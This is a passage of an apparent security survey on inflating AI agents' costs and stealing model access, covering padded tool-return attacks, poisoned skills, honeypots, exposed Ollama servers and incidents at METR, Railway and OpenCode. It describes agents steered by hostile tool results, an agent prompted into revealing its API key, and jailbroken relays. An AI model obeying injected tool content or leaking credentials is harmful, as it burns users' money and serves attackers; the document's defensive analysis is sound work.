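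A malicious tool can also make the agent work for the attacker. LeechHijack does this by inserting unauthorised tasks into the results that tools return. According to Zhang and colleagues, its evaluation covered accuracy on the original task and audits of what remained in the agent's memory afterwards. An attacker who wants free work has reason to keep the extra usage small, so the bill is unlikely to reveal it. The content log is more likely to, because the extra work would appear there as text unrelated to the user's request.

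Some agents are vulnerable because of flaws in their own code. AgentDoS, a tool presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, looks for such flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and steering them towards suspicious code. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, it found 36 flaws that let someone exhaust resources, in 16 of 20 open-source agents. This is good evidence that such flaws are common in open-source agents, but it doesn't show how much each could cost.

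### Six attacks on one test bench

These studies all used different agents, tasks and baselines, whereas DoW-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' test bench for denial of wallet, runs six kinds of attack through the same agent loop. Each session starts afresh with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, and the attacker controls only what an approved tool returns. The main experiment has 243 runs, including normal ones, across six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3 235B.

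The researchers could calculate the cost at list prices for 78 sessions, 69 of them attacks. The other sessions ran on services with no listed price. The 78 priced sessions draw on 13 runs beyond the main 243.

| Attack | What the tool returns | Median cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Bulky text that invites another call | $1.29 | $3.40 | 14 of 16 |
| Varied padding | Similar text in changing forms and sizes | $1.07 | $2.99 | 12 of 14 |
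| Tool chain | A reason to call a different tool next | $0.36 | $1.07 | 2 of 3 |
| Delayed growth | Small results at first, larger ones later | $0.58 | $0.72 | 17 of 19 |
| Long output | Requests for lengthy written analysis | $0.06 | $0.81 | 1 of 3 |
| Adaptive | Text whose size depends on whether the agent keeps going | $0.08 | $1.37 | 5 of 14 |
| None (normal sessions) | Ordinary results | $0.01 | $0.03 | 0 of 9 |

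Of the 69 priced attacks, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while the most expensive normal session cost 2.5 cents. The crudest attack cost the most. The tool-chain and long-output rows have only three priced sessions each, too few to tell much about how those attacks compare with the others.

The same attack affected models very differently. With plain padding, the median amplification factor was 5,778 on GPT-4o and 107 on GPT-4o mini. On Llama 3.3 70B, all nine padding sessions ended within two turns, and the median was 40, slightly below the 42 of normal sessions. Delayed growth and the adaptive attack made Llama's sessions last longer and raised its median to between 113 and 119. Repeating a run could change the result as much as changing the model. Over 11 runs of varied padding on Llama, the median factor was 1, meaning the agent stopped after one call, but the highest was 2,437.

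Much of this variation comes from how many turns the agent takes. Across the combinations of model and attack, the average amplification factor rose closely with the average number of turns (a correlation of 0.79). Counting only the first two to four turns of 44 recorded attacks reduced the gap between the more and less susceptible models from about 4 times to 1.5 times. Developers can change a model's tendency to continue with every release, so these results can't be carried over to newer models. For example, results from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, don't show how long GPT-6 Astra would keep using a padded tool.

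The gap between $3.40 and 2.5 cents also needs some care, because it compares long hostile sessions with nine short normal ones. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues matched attacks and normal work at four turns and four tool calls each, and counted only sessions that finished the task. After cache discounts, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as normal sessions. Each condition had only five sessions, but the result suggests that cost alone may not distinguish a hijacked agent from an honest one that makes many calls.

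The attacks also did not always drain money quickly. In a live test on one cheap model, two simultaneous padding sessions spent about 12 cents a minute, a rate at which losing $10 would take 86 minutes. Sessions staggered over time would have taken more than 16 hours to spend the same amount. Each run stopped after two turns, so allowing more turns would raise the rate. A real attacker who wanted to do serious damage would need expensive models, loose limits or a tool that many people use. The experiments can't show which of these an attacker would choose, or whether anyone would attempt the attack, because the researchers set the attacker's goal and the victims' limits.

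### Keeping, dropping or compressing old returns

Longer sessions also write more and call more tools, so the link between turns and cost doesn't show how much of the bill comes from re-reading old tool returns. The best evidence on this comes from the experiment in the previous section, in which Zhang and colleagues kept, dropped or summarized older tool returns.

Each of the 12 tasks had two versions. In one, the returns repeated known facts and added useless bulk, much as a padding attack does. In the other, each return held a record that the agent needed later. With three policies and two providers, Groq and Mistral, this came to 144 sessions.

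The agent chose its own actions in every run. Replaying recorded sessions with the old text removed would have been simpler, but it would have missed any extra work an agent does when it lacks information.

In the version with useless bulk, keeping everything cost 21% to 36% more on average, and it cost more in 47 of 48 paired comparisons. In the exception, the agent whose history was dropped wrote enough extra output to cancel the saving.

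In the version where the tool returns contained records the agent needed, dropping the returns also cut the bill, by about 18% on Groq and 28% on Mistral, but most of the tasks failed. An operator who looked only at spending would have judged it a success. Hostile tool returns are hard to handle because padding and the facts the agent needs can arrive in the same text, and software that discards both saves money but makes the task fail. Compression kept the facts and dropped most of the bulk, but it relied on code written to pick out the facts that mattered in these tasks, which a general-purpose agent seldom has.

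### Tests on 2026 models

Clawdrain included two models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and both still paid for the extra stages. A revised version of OverThink provides the other recent evidence. Kumar and colleagues planted puzzles in the README files, code or skills of 90 small projects and gave them to three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.4, OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, and Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4.5. The agents passed every unit test, with or without the puzzles. Skills were the most effective hiding place, and multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode. (The paper's abstract gives 17 times for coding agents, but 12.7 is the highest average in its results.)

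A rule that monitors only reasoning tokens can miss most of the cost an attack adds. With a poisoned skill, Codex and Claude Code used only a few hundred more reasoning tokens, but their output tokens rose from about 2,500 to about 10,000 because the agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzle. In OpenCode, the same rule would have caught nearly all of the added cost, because reasoning tokens rose by more than 8,000 and output tokens by only about 200.

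Newer models do not seem to waste fewer tokens under attack. On the FreshQA questions, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, that is about 20 cents per poisoned answer. These totals include ordinary reasoning, so part of the increase may come from Fable 5 reasoning longer on every question. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

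## Decoy servers and internet scans

Security companies use honeypots to find out whether people outside a laboratory want to use tokens that someone else pays for. A *honeypot* is a key or server that its owner exposes on purpose and uses for nothing else. It has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every call in the log as uninvited. In a company's ordinary logs, an analyst has to pick out a thief's calls from thousands of legitimate ones, and any rule for doing so will flag some innocent users.

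Not all uninvited callers are criminals, because security researchers also scan the internet, and cloud companies search for leaked keys so they can warn the owners. A honeypot's owner knows that its callers had no permission, but still has to work out what they wanted.

### What thieves do with a cloud key

The security company Sysdig coined the word "LLMjacking" in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials from a machine running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. They first checked what the credentials could access, using a script that could test keys for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock. On Bedrock, they asked a model for an answer of impossible length. An "access denied" error would have meant that the key couldn't use that model. AWS instead returned an error about the length, which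 showed the intruders that the key worked and the model was switched on, without generating any tokens. The check is recorded as an error in the audit log but adds no charge to the bill.

They then checked whether the account's content logging was on. Brucato also found a reference in their code to OAI Reverse Proxy, an open-source relay that refuses AWS keys with content logging switched on, to protect its users' "privacy". A client matching that program then tried to call models with the stolen credentials. Brucato infers from the relay that the intruders meant to sell access, which is plausible, but the post identifies no buyers.

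The same post estimated that such an attack could cost a victim $46,000 a day. This hypothetical figure assumes that the thief uses the full quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, all day, split evenly between input and output tokens. If 90% of the tokens were input, the same traffic would cost about $28,000.

Permiso, another security company, had responded to several such thefts, but none of the victims had logged prompts and responses, so nobody knew what the thieves were doing with the models. *When AI Gets Hijacked* describes the decoy Permiso built to find out. On 25 June 2024, the company put an AWS key in a public file on GitHub and turned on prompt and response logging. Strangers tried the key on Bedrock within minutes. Over the next six weeks, visitors from twelve networks checked which models were available, filled in access forms and read the logging settings.

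Heavy use started on 5 August, about 40 days after the leak. Over two days, Permiso logged more than 75,000 successful calls, or roughly one every two seconds, nearly all from a single address in Moldova. The prompts came from a role-play chat service whose operator used common jailbreaks. Almost all the content was sexual, and a small part of it involved child sexual abuse. Permiso never identified the service. Many of the characters' names also appeared on a public role-play site, but Permiso considers that circumstantial evidence.

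Because of the delay, a customer who watched only spending would have had little reason to worry in July, although the audit log already held weeks of suspicious calls. Several published detection rules look for this probing step. Permiso doesn't explain the delay. Perhaps one party collected the key and another used it later, but one decoy isn't enough to establish that.

AWS noticed the leak on the first day and opened a support case. On 1 August it attached a policy meant to restrict leaked keys, but the policy did not yet cover Bedrock. AWS blocked the model calls about 35 hours after the surge began, and in October it extended the policy to cover them.

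Even 75,000 calls may not cost much. If each call hypothetically used 2,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 300 output tokens at $15 per million, the two days of traffic would have cost about $790. Longer conversations would cost more, but this traffic was probably far below the volume in Sysdig's worst case.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported a tenfold increase in model requests during July 2024. That may not mean more people were involved, since a single busy relay can multiply a honeypot's traffic overnight, as Permiso's surge suggests. Sysdig also found that the number of IP addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year. This is better evidence that more people had taken up LLMjacking, though one person can use many addresses.

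### Visitors to open model servers

Some model servers don't require a key. Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own hardware, asks for no password, but by default it accepts connections only from the same computer. Once an owner opens it to the internet, strangers can list its models, run them and load new ones (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*).

The security company GreyNoise ran decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026. Its report *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* counts 91,403 "attack sessions", which are visits to a decoy, not agent tasks. Two IP addresses made 80,469 of these visits in eleven days, trying more than 73 models from every major family. GreyNoise thinks the operators were looking for misconfigured relays that would give them free access to commercial models. The prompts were harmless, such as "hi" or a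 question about how many states there are in the United States. According to IT Brew's *Cyberattackers taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026), a volunteer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, independently reported the same question about states. GreyNoise's Bob Rudis told IT Brew that the answers help tell one model from another, and that brokers who sell access would value a list of the models found.

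GreyNoise judged that a second campaign on the same decoys was probably the work of security researchers or bug hunters. These visitors tried to make the server connect to an outside address, which is a standard way to confirm a flaw. Counting every visit as a theft attempt would have included them.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a three-stage supply chain, based on about 35,000 attack sessions that their company, Pillar Security, recorded on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Automated scanners first catalogue exposed model servers. A second set of machines then tests each server by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. Finally, a marketplace called silver.inc sells access to more than 30 model providers at 40% to 60% off, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and takes cryptocurrency and PayPal.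 The tests came two to eight hours after public scanning of the decoys, so the operators were either using public search engines for exposed machines, such as Shodan and Censys, or scanning for themselves.

The 35,000 sessions came from several groups over 40 days, not just from this operation, according to a companion report by Cohen and Fogel. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for tool servers, the programs through which agents reach files, databases and other systems. Exposing a tool server can be worse than exposing a model, because an intruder may be able to read source code or run commands through it. Pillar found no confirmed link between the two campaigns.

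The first two stages of Bizarre Bazaar are better supported than the last. Pillar saw the testing on its own decoys, and the marketplace advertised openly, but Pillar couldn't use the decoys to observe a customer's prompt arriving through silver.inc. Part of the evidence linking the testing machine to the marketplace is that both use the same block of 256 addresses at a hosting company, but unrelated customers may share that block. The testing has independent support from GreyNoise, because the testing machine Pillar identified is also one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses and made 30,514 of the sessions there. Because of this overlap, the two companies' totals shouldn't be added together as if they described different attackers.

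Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* gives the most detailed picture of what the probing looks like in a log. Its decoys imitated Ollama and three other AI programs and ran from 22 February to 3 June 2026. Visitors usually wanted to know whether the server was running, which model it ran, and what it could do. About 60,000 requests from 235 addresses were greetings such as "hi" and "ping", or checks of the software version. Another 31,000, from about a thousand addresses, read the list of models. Visitors asked the model to identify itself only 446 times. One machine sent "Hi" to each of eight models exactly 2,619 times. Another greeted 31 models about 23,000 times in all while it cycled through 40 guessed keys. Because those two machines made roughly 44,000 requests, the number of addresses is a better guide than the number of requests to how many people are looking, though still a rough one.

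### Attack tools that run on other people's models

On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw a program use the model on an open Ollama server to plan break-ins (Clark, 2026, *LLMjacking evolved*). The program identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote code to exploit them, and chose the next step from the results. It sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could read the whole design. Over about eight and a half hours, its developer added stages and rewrote others, and the program still had these changes when it returned two days later.

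The program requested at least seven models by name. Three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't run on Ollama. Its developer had apparently built it for paid services and then pointed it at a free server.

Every target was on a private network, and several were invented practice applications, so Sysdig couldn't tell whether the author was a criminal or someone learning security testing. Either way, the author was using somebody else's machine without permission. Most owners of exposed servers probably aren't watching them, though Clark goes too far in saying this is true "by definition", since an owner can monitor a server and still misconfigure it. An owner who isn't watching closely would see a busier processor and an open port, but couldn't tell a hacking tool from a chatbot without a content log.

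Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes earlier cases. On 19 March 2026, a visitor connected a decoy to HexStrike AI, a tool server that gives an agent more than 150 hacking tools. Another visitor had a real target, and Zenity blocked the attempt before it finished. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by October, attackers had built an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

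### Counting what is exposed

Unlike a honeypot, whose owner waits for visitors, an internet scan counts the keys and servers that thieves could find. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Leon reports in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the search found 2,863 working Google keys that could call Gemini.

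Most owners of the exposed keys had probably not been careless, because for years Google told developers to put keys for services like Maps into web pages, where any visitor can read them. Those keys only identified the project to bill. If anyone later switched on Gemini in the same project, an old Maps key with no restrictions could also call Gemini, and Google sent no warning. Some of the keys belonged to banks, security companies and Google itself. Google at first called the keys' access to Gemini intended behaviour, then reclassified it as a bug and began blocking it.

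Published counts of open model servers differ by a factor of more than twenty. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers over 293 days of scanning, but 36% of them appeared only once. Cornelißen reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 on a single day, 10 November 2026.

| What the scanners found | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Google keys on web pages that could call Gemini | November 2025 archive | 2,863 |
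| Ollama servers reachable at least once | Over 293 days | 175,108 |
| The core that generated most sightings | Over the same 293 days | 23,000 |
| Ollama servers open on one day | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Of those, servers with signs of strangers' access | 10 November 2026 | 4,209 |

The largest figure is a running total, so it includes machines that were exposed for only an afternoon, and it may count a home computer several times if its internet address changed. The one-day figure is closer to the number of machines a thief could use at any moment. The difference between the figures doesn't mean that exposure fell during 2026, because the scanners used different methods. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports growth over nine months for exposed AI tools in general.

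Rapid7 found strangers' entries in the model lists of 4,209 servers, 54.8% of those it discovered, which is the closest figure to a rate of real victims. On 3,091 servers the entries included marker names of the kind that automated tools leave behind, and on 1,817 they included models loaded from a bare internet address. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November. Strangers may have used a larger share of the servers, because running an already installed model leaves nothing in the list. But some of the markers may come from researchers like those GreyNoise described, and a marker doesn't show that anyone ran up costs.

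Hijacking an Ollama server usually uses the owner's electricity and ties up their graphics card, but doesn't run up a bill per token. However, 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to an Ollama account, a stranger could spend from it. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

### Thieves who never touch the bait

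Honeypots attract people who search public places. A thief who takes a particular company's key from an employee's laptop, or buys it after it was taken, has no reason to visit one. Scans are also limited. Truffle's count covers keys in archived web pages but not those in private code or chat messages. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) describes another way keys leak, in which exposed chatbot software displayed its owner's API keys in plain text.

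Careful thieves may also avoid decoys. Permiso had to turn on content logging to learn anything about the prompts, but by default the most popular relay program skips AWS keys that have it on. The role-play operator either used different software or had changed the setting, so its traffic may not be typical of stolen access. A decoy without content logging would attract more relays, but its owner couldn't read what they sent.

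The cost attacks shown in the laboratory are missing from honeypot reports for a different reason. Padded tool returns and endless loops need a working agent doing a task for a user, and a typical decoy has no such user. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that nobody attempts them.

Decoys can measure how quickly thieves find an exposed key, but not how many real keys they abuse. Permiso's key attracted visitors within minutes because Permiso had left it on GitHub, where thieves search constantly. A key in a less popular place might sit unnoticed for months. Truffle found that 2,863 keys worked, but only Google and the account holders could check how many a stranger had used. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent bills in the hundreds of thousands, so the losses are real in at least some cases.

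## Incident reports of stolen access and large bills

Incident reports describe thefts from organisations that were using their keys for real work, so they can include how long the victim took to notice and who paid. Decoys cannot provide this information because their owners expect a theft and limit the damage in advance. The reports come from victims, the security companies they hire, and journalists who summarise both. Few cover a theft from start to finish. A company may publish the size of the bill without explaining how the thief got in, or the reverse.

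### Three weeks on a research group's key

One of the most complete accounts comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal server rented from AWS and had deliberately put the agents' control page on the internet behind a Google login. The page's AI-written code had a "fail-open" flaw, meaning that it let everybody in when the login check failed. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the agents.

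METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching lists of newly registered websites for names related to LLMs or agents. The attacker then prompted an agent to reveal its API key, and added a login key to the server so they could return. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the API key to run publicly available models. The usage would have cost about $600,000, but METR had received the credits for free.

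METR gives three reasons for not noticing the theft. First, its ordinary use is large and irregular because it runs big evaluations, and staff were used to seeing strange, often spurious errors when testing unreleased models. A burst of "rate limit exceeded" messages therefore did not make them suspect theft. Second, METR's internal dashboard did not show refused requests to all users at the time. Third, nobody was paying for the tokens, so no budget ran out, and METR could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

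The lack of a bill probably mattered less than it seems, because a monthly invoice could easily have arrived after the three weeks were over. A prepaid balance or card limit would have helped more, since either would have run out partway through. METR's irregular usage is harder to fix. The theft averaged about $28,600 a day, which would be alarming at most companies, but METR's staff had to work out whether it came from somebody's evaluation.

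Once they recognised that it did not, they traced the usage to the researcher's server, revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and alerted the AI company that had supplied the credits. METR lost no money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the $600,000 as a commercial value, not a direct loss. The AI company, which METR does not name, bore whatever the computation cost. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can and removed alerts that were mostly noise, but someone still has to read the alerts for them to work.

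### Intruders who switch the models on

Google's security teams describe faster thefts in *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026. The report draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled during the year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the report includes incidents with fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and some organisations were charged up to $1 million in total before the attackers lost access.

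Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a thief who made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs. The stolen keys supplied Jet Night, a relay that offers unlimited use for about $60 a month.

Those two numbers work out to about $2 per call, while the parcel query in the first section cost 3 cents for three calls. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which is near the top of current price lists, a $2 call could contain 150,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. That looks more like agents re-reading long histories than people chatting, but the published totals don't include the token counts needed to confirm it.

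The thieves mostly got in with stolen cloud credentials, such as the key of a *service account*, which identifies a program instead of a person. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and checked them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. A small successful request leaves no error in the audit log, unlike the check that Brucato described, and it looks like any other call unless someone notices that the IP address or client software is new.

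In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had not been using AI services, and the thieves turned them on with stolen credentials. Such a company has no usage baseline, but the first model call in its account is already suspicious. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security event.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes the report on two further cases. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 tried to create more API keys and enable more services in its victims' cloud projects, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another thief signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models, and kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around per-account limits. The thief also watched the billing page to see how the charges were growing.

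Rotating accounts in this way hides the theft from a rule that counts calls per identity, because each identity makes only a modest number. The total across all identities still rises, and the audit log shows many short-lived accounts. Names are a less reliable sign of theft. Help Net Security describes a backdoor account disguised as an internal billing optimisation tool, and a thief who registered a web address resembling one of the victim's internal machines and sent the stolen traffic through it.

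CrowdStrike's case from May 2026 had a much higher request rate, though not necessarily a higher rate of spending. SiliconANGLE reports that an intruder gave a compromised identity administrator privileges and submitted the form that a cloud provider requires before it unlocks certain models. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the provider began throttling, which means automatically refusing calls above a set rate. CrowdStrike (2026) describes the financial and operational impact as large-scale.

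The number of requests is weak evidence of the cost. The quota in Brucato's worst case, 500,000 tokens a minute, would allow only five tokens per request over the two minutes. Unless this account had far higher limits, the requests were tiny or the provider refused most of them. Even if every request had succeeded and used the 2,000 input and 300 output tokens assumed earlier for Permiso's decoy, the total would have been about $2,100. The more useful traces came before the requests, when the identity gained administrator rights and someone filled in the form.

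### A startup's two days in February

A three-person company in Mexico appears to have had the largest loss relative to its normal spending. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the company usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services but received a bill for $82,314. Its developers say that someone compromised their key between 11 and 12 February 2026 and used it for Gemini 3 Pro's text and image models.

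Tech Newsday calls this a roughly 455-fold increase, but that compares two days of spending with a month's. The company would normally have spent about $12 in two days, so its spending rate rose nearly 7,000-fold. If the thief spent evenly over the 48 hours, they used up the company's normal monthly budget in a little over six minutes.

The thief therefore spent only about 40% more per hour than the one who used METR's key, but the theft should have been far easier to spot. A limit of $1,800, ten times the startup's usual monthly spending, would have stopped the thief after about an hour and prevented 98% of the loss, assuming the provider counted the spending without delay. The same limit on METR's key would probably have stopped its legitimate evaluations.

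The Daily Perspective's *Google's $82,000 Wake-Up Call* (2026) covered the theft together with Truffle Security's search for exposed Google keys. The overlap in timing between the two is not evidence that the startup's key was among those exposed, because keys leak in many ways.

### Keys stored on other people's platforms

The startup's own key leaked, but in October 2026 thieves targeted companies that hold thousands of other people's keys. Developers often run their applications on hosting platforms and store passwords and API keys there as *environment variables*, settings that a program reads when it starts. One break-in at a platform can expose the keys of many customers who made no mistake.

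*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, by the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz, attributes a wave of LLMjacking to a series of attacks on these platforms by AI agents. At least 14 platforms had reported incidents by early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a Spanish-language account of Wiz's findings. Wiz found no flaw common to all the break-ins, and not enough evidence to attribute them all to one group.

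Wiz traced the use of two companies' keys after a thief took them from one of the platforms. In both cases the first unauthorised call came within 30 minutes, as a single request from a home internet address that tested keys from several organisations. Over the next few days the first key was used for between 14 and 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. On the fourth day heavy traffic began, with about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock in 30 hours, roughly 90% of them successful, before the company fixed the problem.

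The second key had restrictions and turned up seven days after the theft in what appeared to be a reseller's pool. One address used it to make about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. The same version of the same program had examined both keys before the heavy use began. Wiz estimates that the two thefts together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

The quiet days resemble the 40-day gap in Permiso's decoy, except that here the keys belonged to real companies. At a cent per call, 120 calls a day would add $1.20 to the bill, too little to trigger a spending alert, and a busy application's call count would hide them. The address and the client program were the best clues, and the company that owned the first key had four days to find them before the theft became expensive.

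Railway, a platform for hosting applications, suffered the breach with the largest published total. The attacker used a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' applications to read files on the underlying machine and took a credential from them. That credential should have worked only for a few narrow tasks, but an internal workflow system accepted it. The attacker copied Railway's source code from that system, studied it, and found a misconfigured identity setting that led to the means of decrypting customers' variables. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* dates the entry to 20 October and the attacker's eviction to the next day.

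Railway's database logs showed that the attacker's queries selected variables whose names matched AI providers' keys and favoured customers with many stored variables. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, coding agents and AI training pipelines accounted for the roughly $740,000 of unauthorised usage that followed.

The attacker may have decrypted the variables of as many as 100,000 customer workspaces, a figure Railway gives as an upper limit. Dividing the bill evenly among them would give $7.40 each, but the selective queries suggest a smaller group with larger losses. Removing the intruder from Railway did not disable the stolen keys, so each customer had to replace its own. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that Railway told every customer to do so. Railway also suspended deployments during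 the investigation, which froze customers' websites and applications.

OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, had a smaller breach four days before Railway's. Its Console service stores a team's API keys centrally so members can use models without seeing the keys. In an email to customers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, the company said that someone had gained access to an old system it was shutting down. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked accounts with outside providers. OpenCode emailed them the next day and alerted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Users reported fraudulent charges ranging from a few hundred dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

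OpenCode said the breach was related to "a large-scale distillation attack", but that explanation is open to dispute. Wiz emphasises resale and describes intermediaries who make stealing keys profitable. Railway suspects that the thieves sold its customers' keys to people who used them for distillation, but it hasn't established whether the attacker ran the resale services.

A victim's usage records are unlikely to show whether stolen access was used for distillation, because some of a relay's customers might be distilling a model while others write code. TechRadar's description of Railway's charges, which includes both coding agents and training pipelines, fits that mixture better than a single distillation campaign. The prompts would be better evidence, if anyone had kept them.

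The security company Safeguard advised OpenCode's users to check their usage from 16 October onward for unfamiliar models and unexpected spikes, and not to assume that a key was safe because its usage looked normal. The gaps of four and seven days in Wiz's two cases support this advice. A customer who saw nothing odd in the bill on 18 October and kept the old key might have checked during such a gap.

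### Fast and slow theft

The table shows average rates, which make these cases easier to compare but hide bursts and pauses. A dash means there is no published total for that rate.

| Theft | Duration | Calls per second | Spending per hour | Time to spend $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's case | 2 minutes | 1,667 | – | – |
| Jet Night's supplier | Under 8 hours | 17 | $125,000 | 5 minutes |
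| Wiz, second key | 13 hours | 36 | $2,300, averaged over both keys | 4 hours |
| Wiz, first key | 30 hours | 7 | $2,300, averaged over both keys | 4 hours |
| Mexican startup | 48 hours | – | $1,700 | 6 hours |
| METR | 3 weeks | – | $1,200 | 8 hours |

Calls per second is a poor guide to financial damage. Wiz's second key received calls at twice the rate of Jet Night's supplier, but the supplier spent money about fifty times as fast as the average for Wiz's two keys. Counting only successful calls, those Wiz recorded cost roughly 6 cents each, compared with about $2 in the Jet Night case. A limit on requests per minute would have restricted the cheaper theft more than the expensive one.

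Costs rose more slowly in the table's incidents than in TechRadar's warning that LLMjacking costs can reach six digits in six minutes. Even Jet Night's supplier, at its average rate, would have needed about 48 minutes to spend $100,000. That is still too fast for a daily report to help, and probably too fast for an email alert sent overnight. The other thefts took several hours to reach even $10,000, so someone who checked spending every hour could have stopped them at a few thousand dollars.

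The METR theft was the slowest, but it went on for so long that it cost more than the startup and Wiz thefts combined. An hourly limit would have to be below $1,200 to catch it, and an organisation that runs large evaluations may exceed that in ordinary work. The theft stood out because METR's staff couldn't match the usage to any planned project. An organisation that tags each evaluation with a name and a budget could look for untagged usage instead of unusually heavy usage, although a thief who copies a key might copy the tags too.

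Railway's total can't go into the table because it sums the losses on many keys over an unstated period. The theft was large for Railway, but it was split into separate charges to customers, each perhaps not much larger than the charge for a busy week.

### Who pays for a thief's tokens

Cloud companies generally follow a principle called *shared responsibility*, under which the provider protects its machines and services and the customer protects its own accounts, keys and settings. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* describes an intrusion that Sysdig observed, in which the intruder found AWS keys in a publicly readable storage folder and became an administrator in under ten minutes. The intruder spread the activity across 19 identities and started using the victim's Bedrock access. AWS responded that its services "operated as designed throughout the incident"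 and blamed the customer's misconfigured storage.

On that view the customer owes the money, since the provider has already run the computation that a valid key requested. The counterargument is that the provider is often better placed to limit the damage. When a customer who normally spends $6 a day is suddenly spending $1,700 an hour, the customer might be asleep, but the provider can detect the jump from its billing data and is the only party that can refuse the next call automatically.

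In practice, some providers refund fraudulent charges. iTnews reports that after the Railway breach, AWS and Google began refunding customers under their fraud policies, and OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one. Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, held to the no-refund policy in its terms of service. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers did not refund.

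OpenRouter may have refused a refund because it is an intermediary. A company that runs its own models can cancel a charge and lose only the cost of the computation, which is presumably less than the list price. An intermediary that has already paid another company for the tokens would lose nearly the whole amount. If that is the reason, a customer's chance of a refund depends partly on where it bought access, however careful it was.

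Who was at fault also seems to matter. Railway's customers had stored their keys where the platform told them to, and an outside company admitted the breach, so their claims were easy to believe. The Mexican developers had only their own word that someone had compromised their key, and as of 5 March 2026 Google had not reduced their bill. We can't tell from these two outcomes whether Google treats the two kinds of claim differently or has changed its practice, since they came eight months apart, with a good deal of publicity about LLMjacking in between.

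A platform's promise to compensate users depends on the platform staying in business. The OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) records an August breach at Zeabur, a Taiwanese hosting company whose founder apologised and promised to compensate users. Infobae reported that by 7 November Zeabur had announced it would close as a result of a breach.

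Uncertainty about refunds is one reason people ask for automatic stops. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, told Global Security Mag that customers should set spending caps with the provider so that one compromised tool can't run up an unlimited bill. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* gives startups the same advice, on the grounds that a cap limits the loss to a known amount. METR, however, would have had to ask its provider to build a cap.

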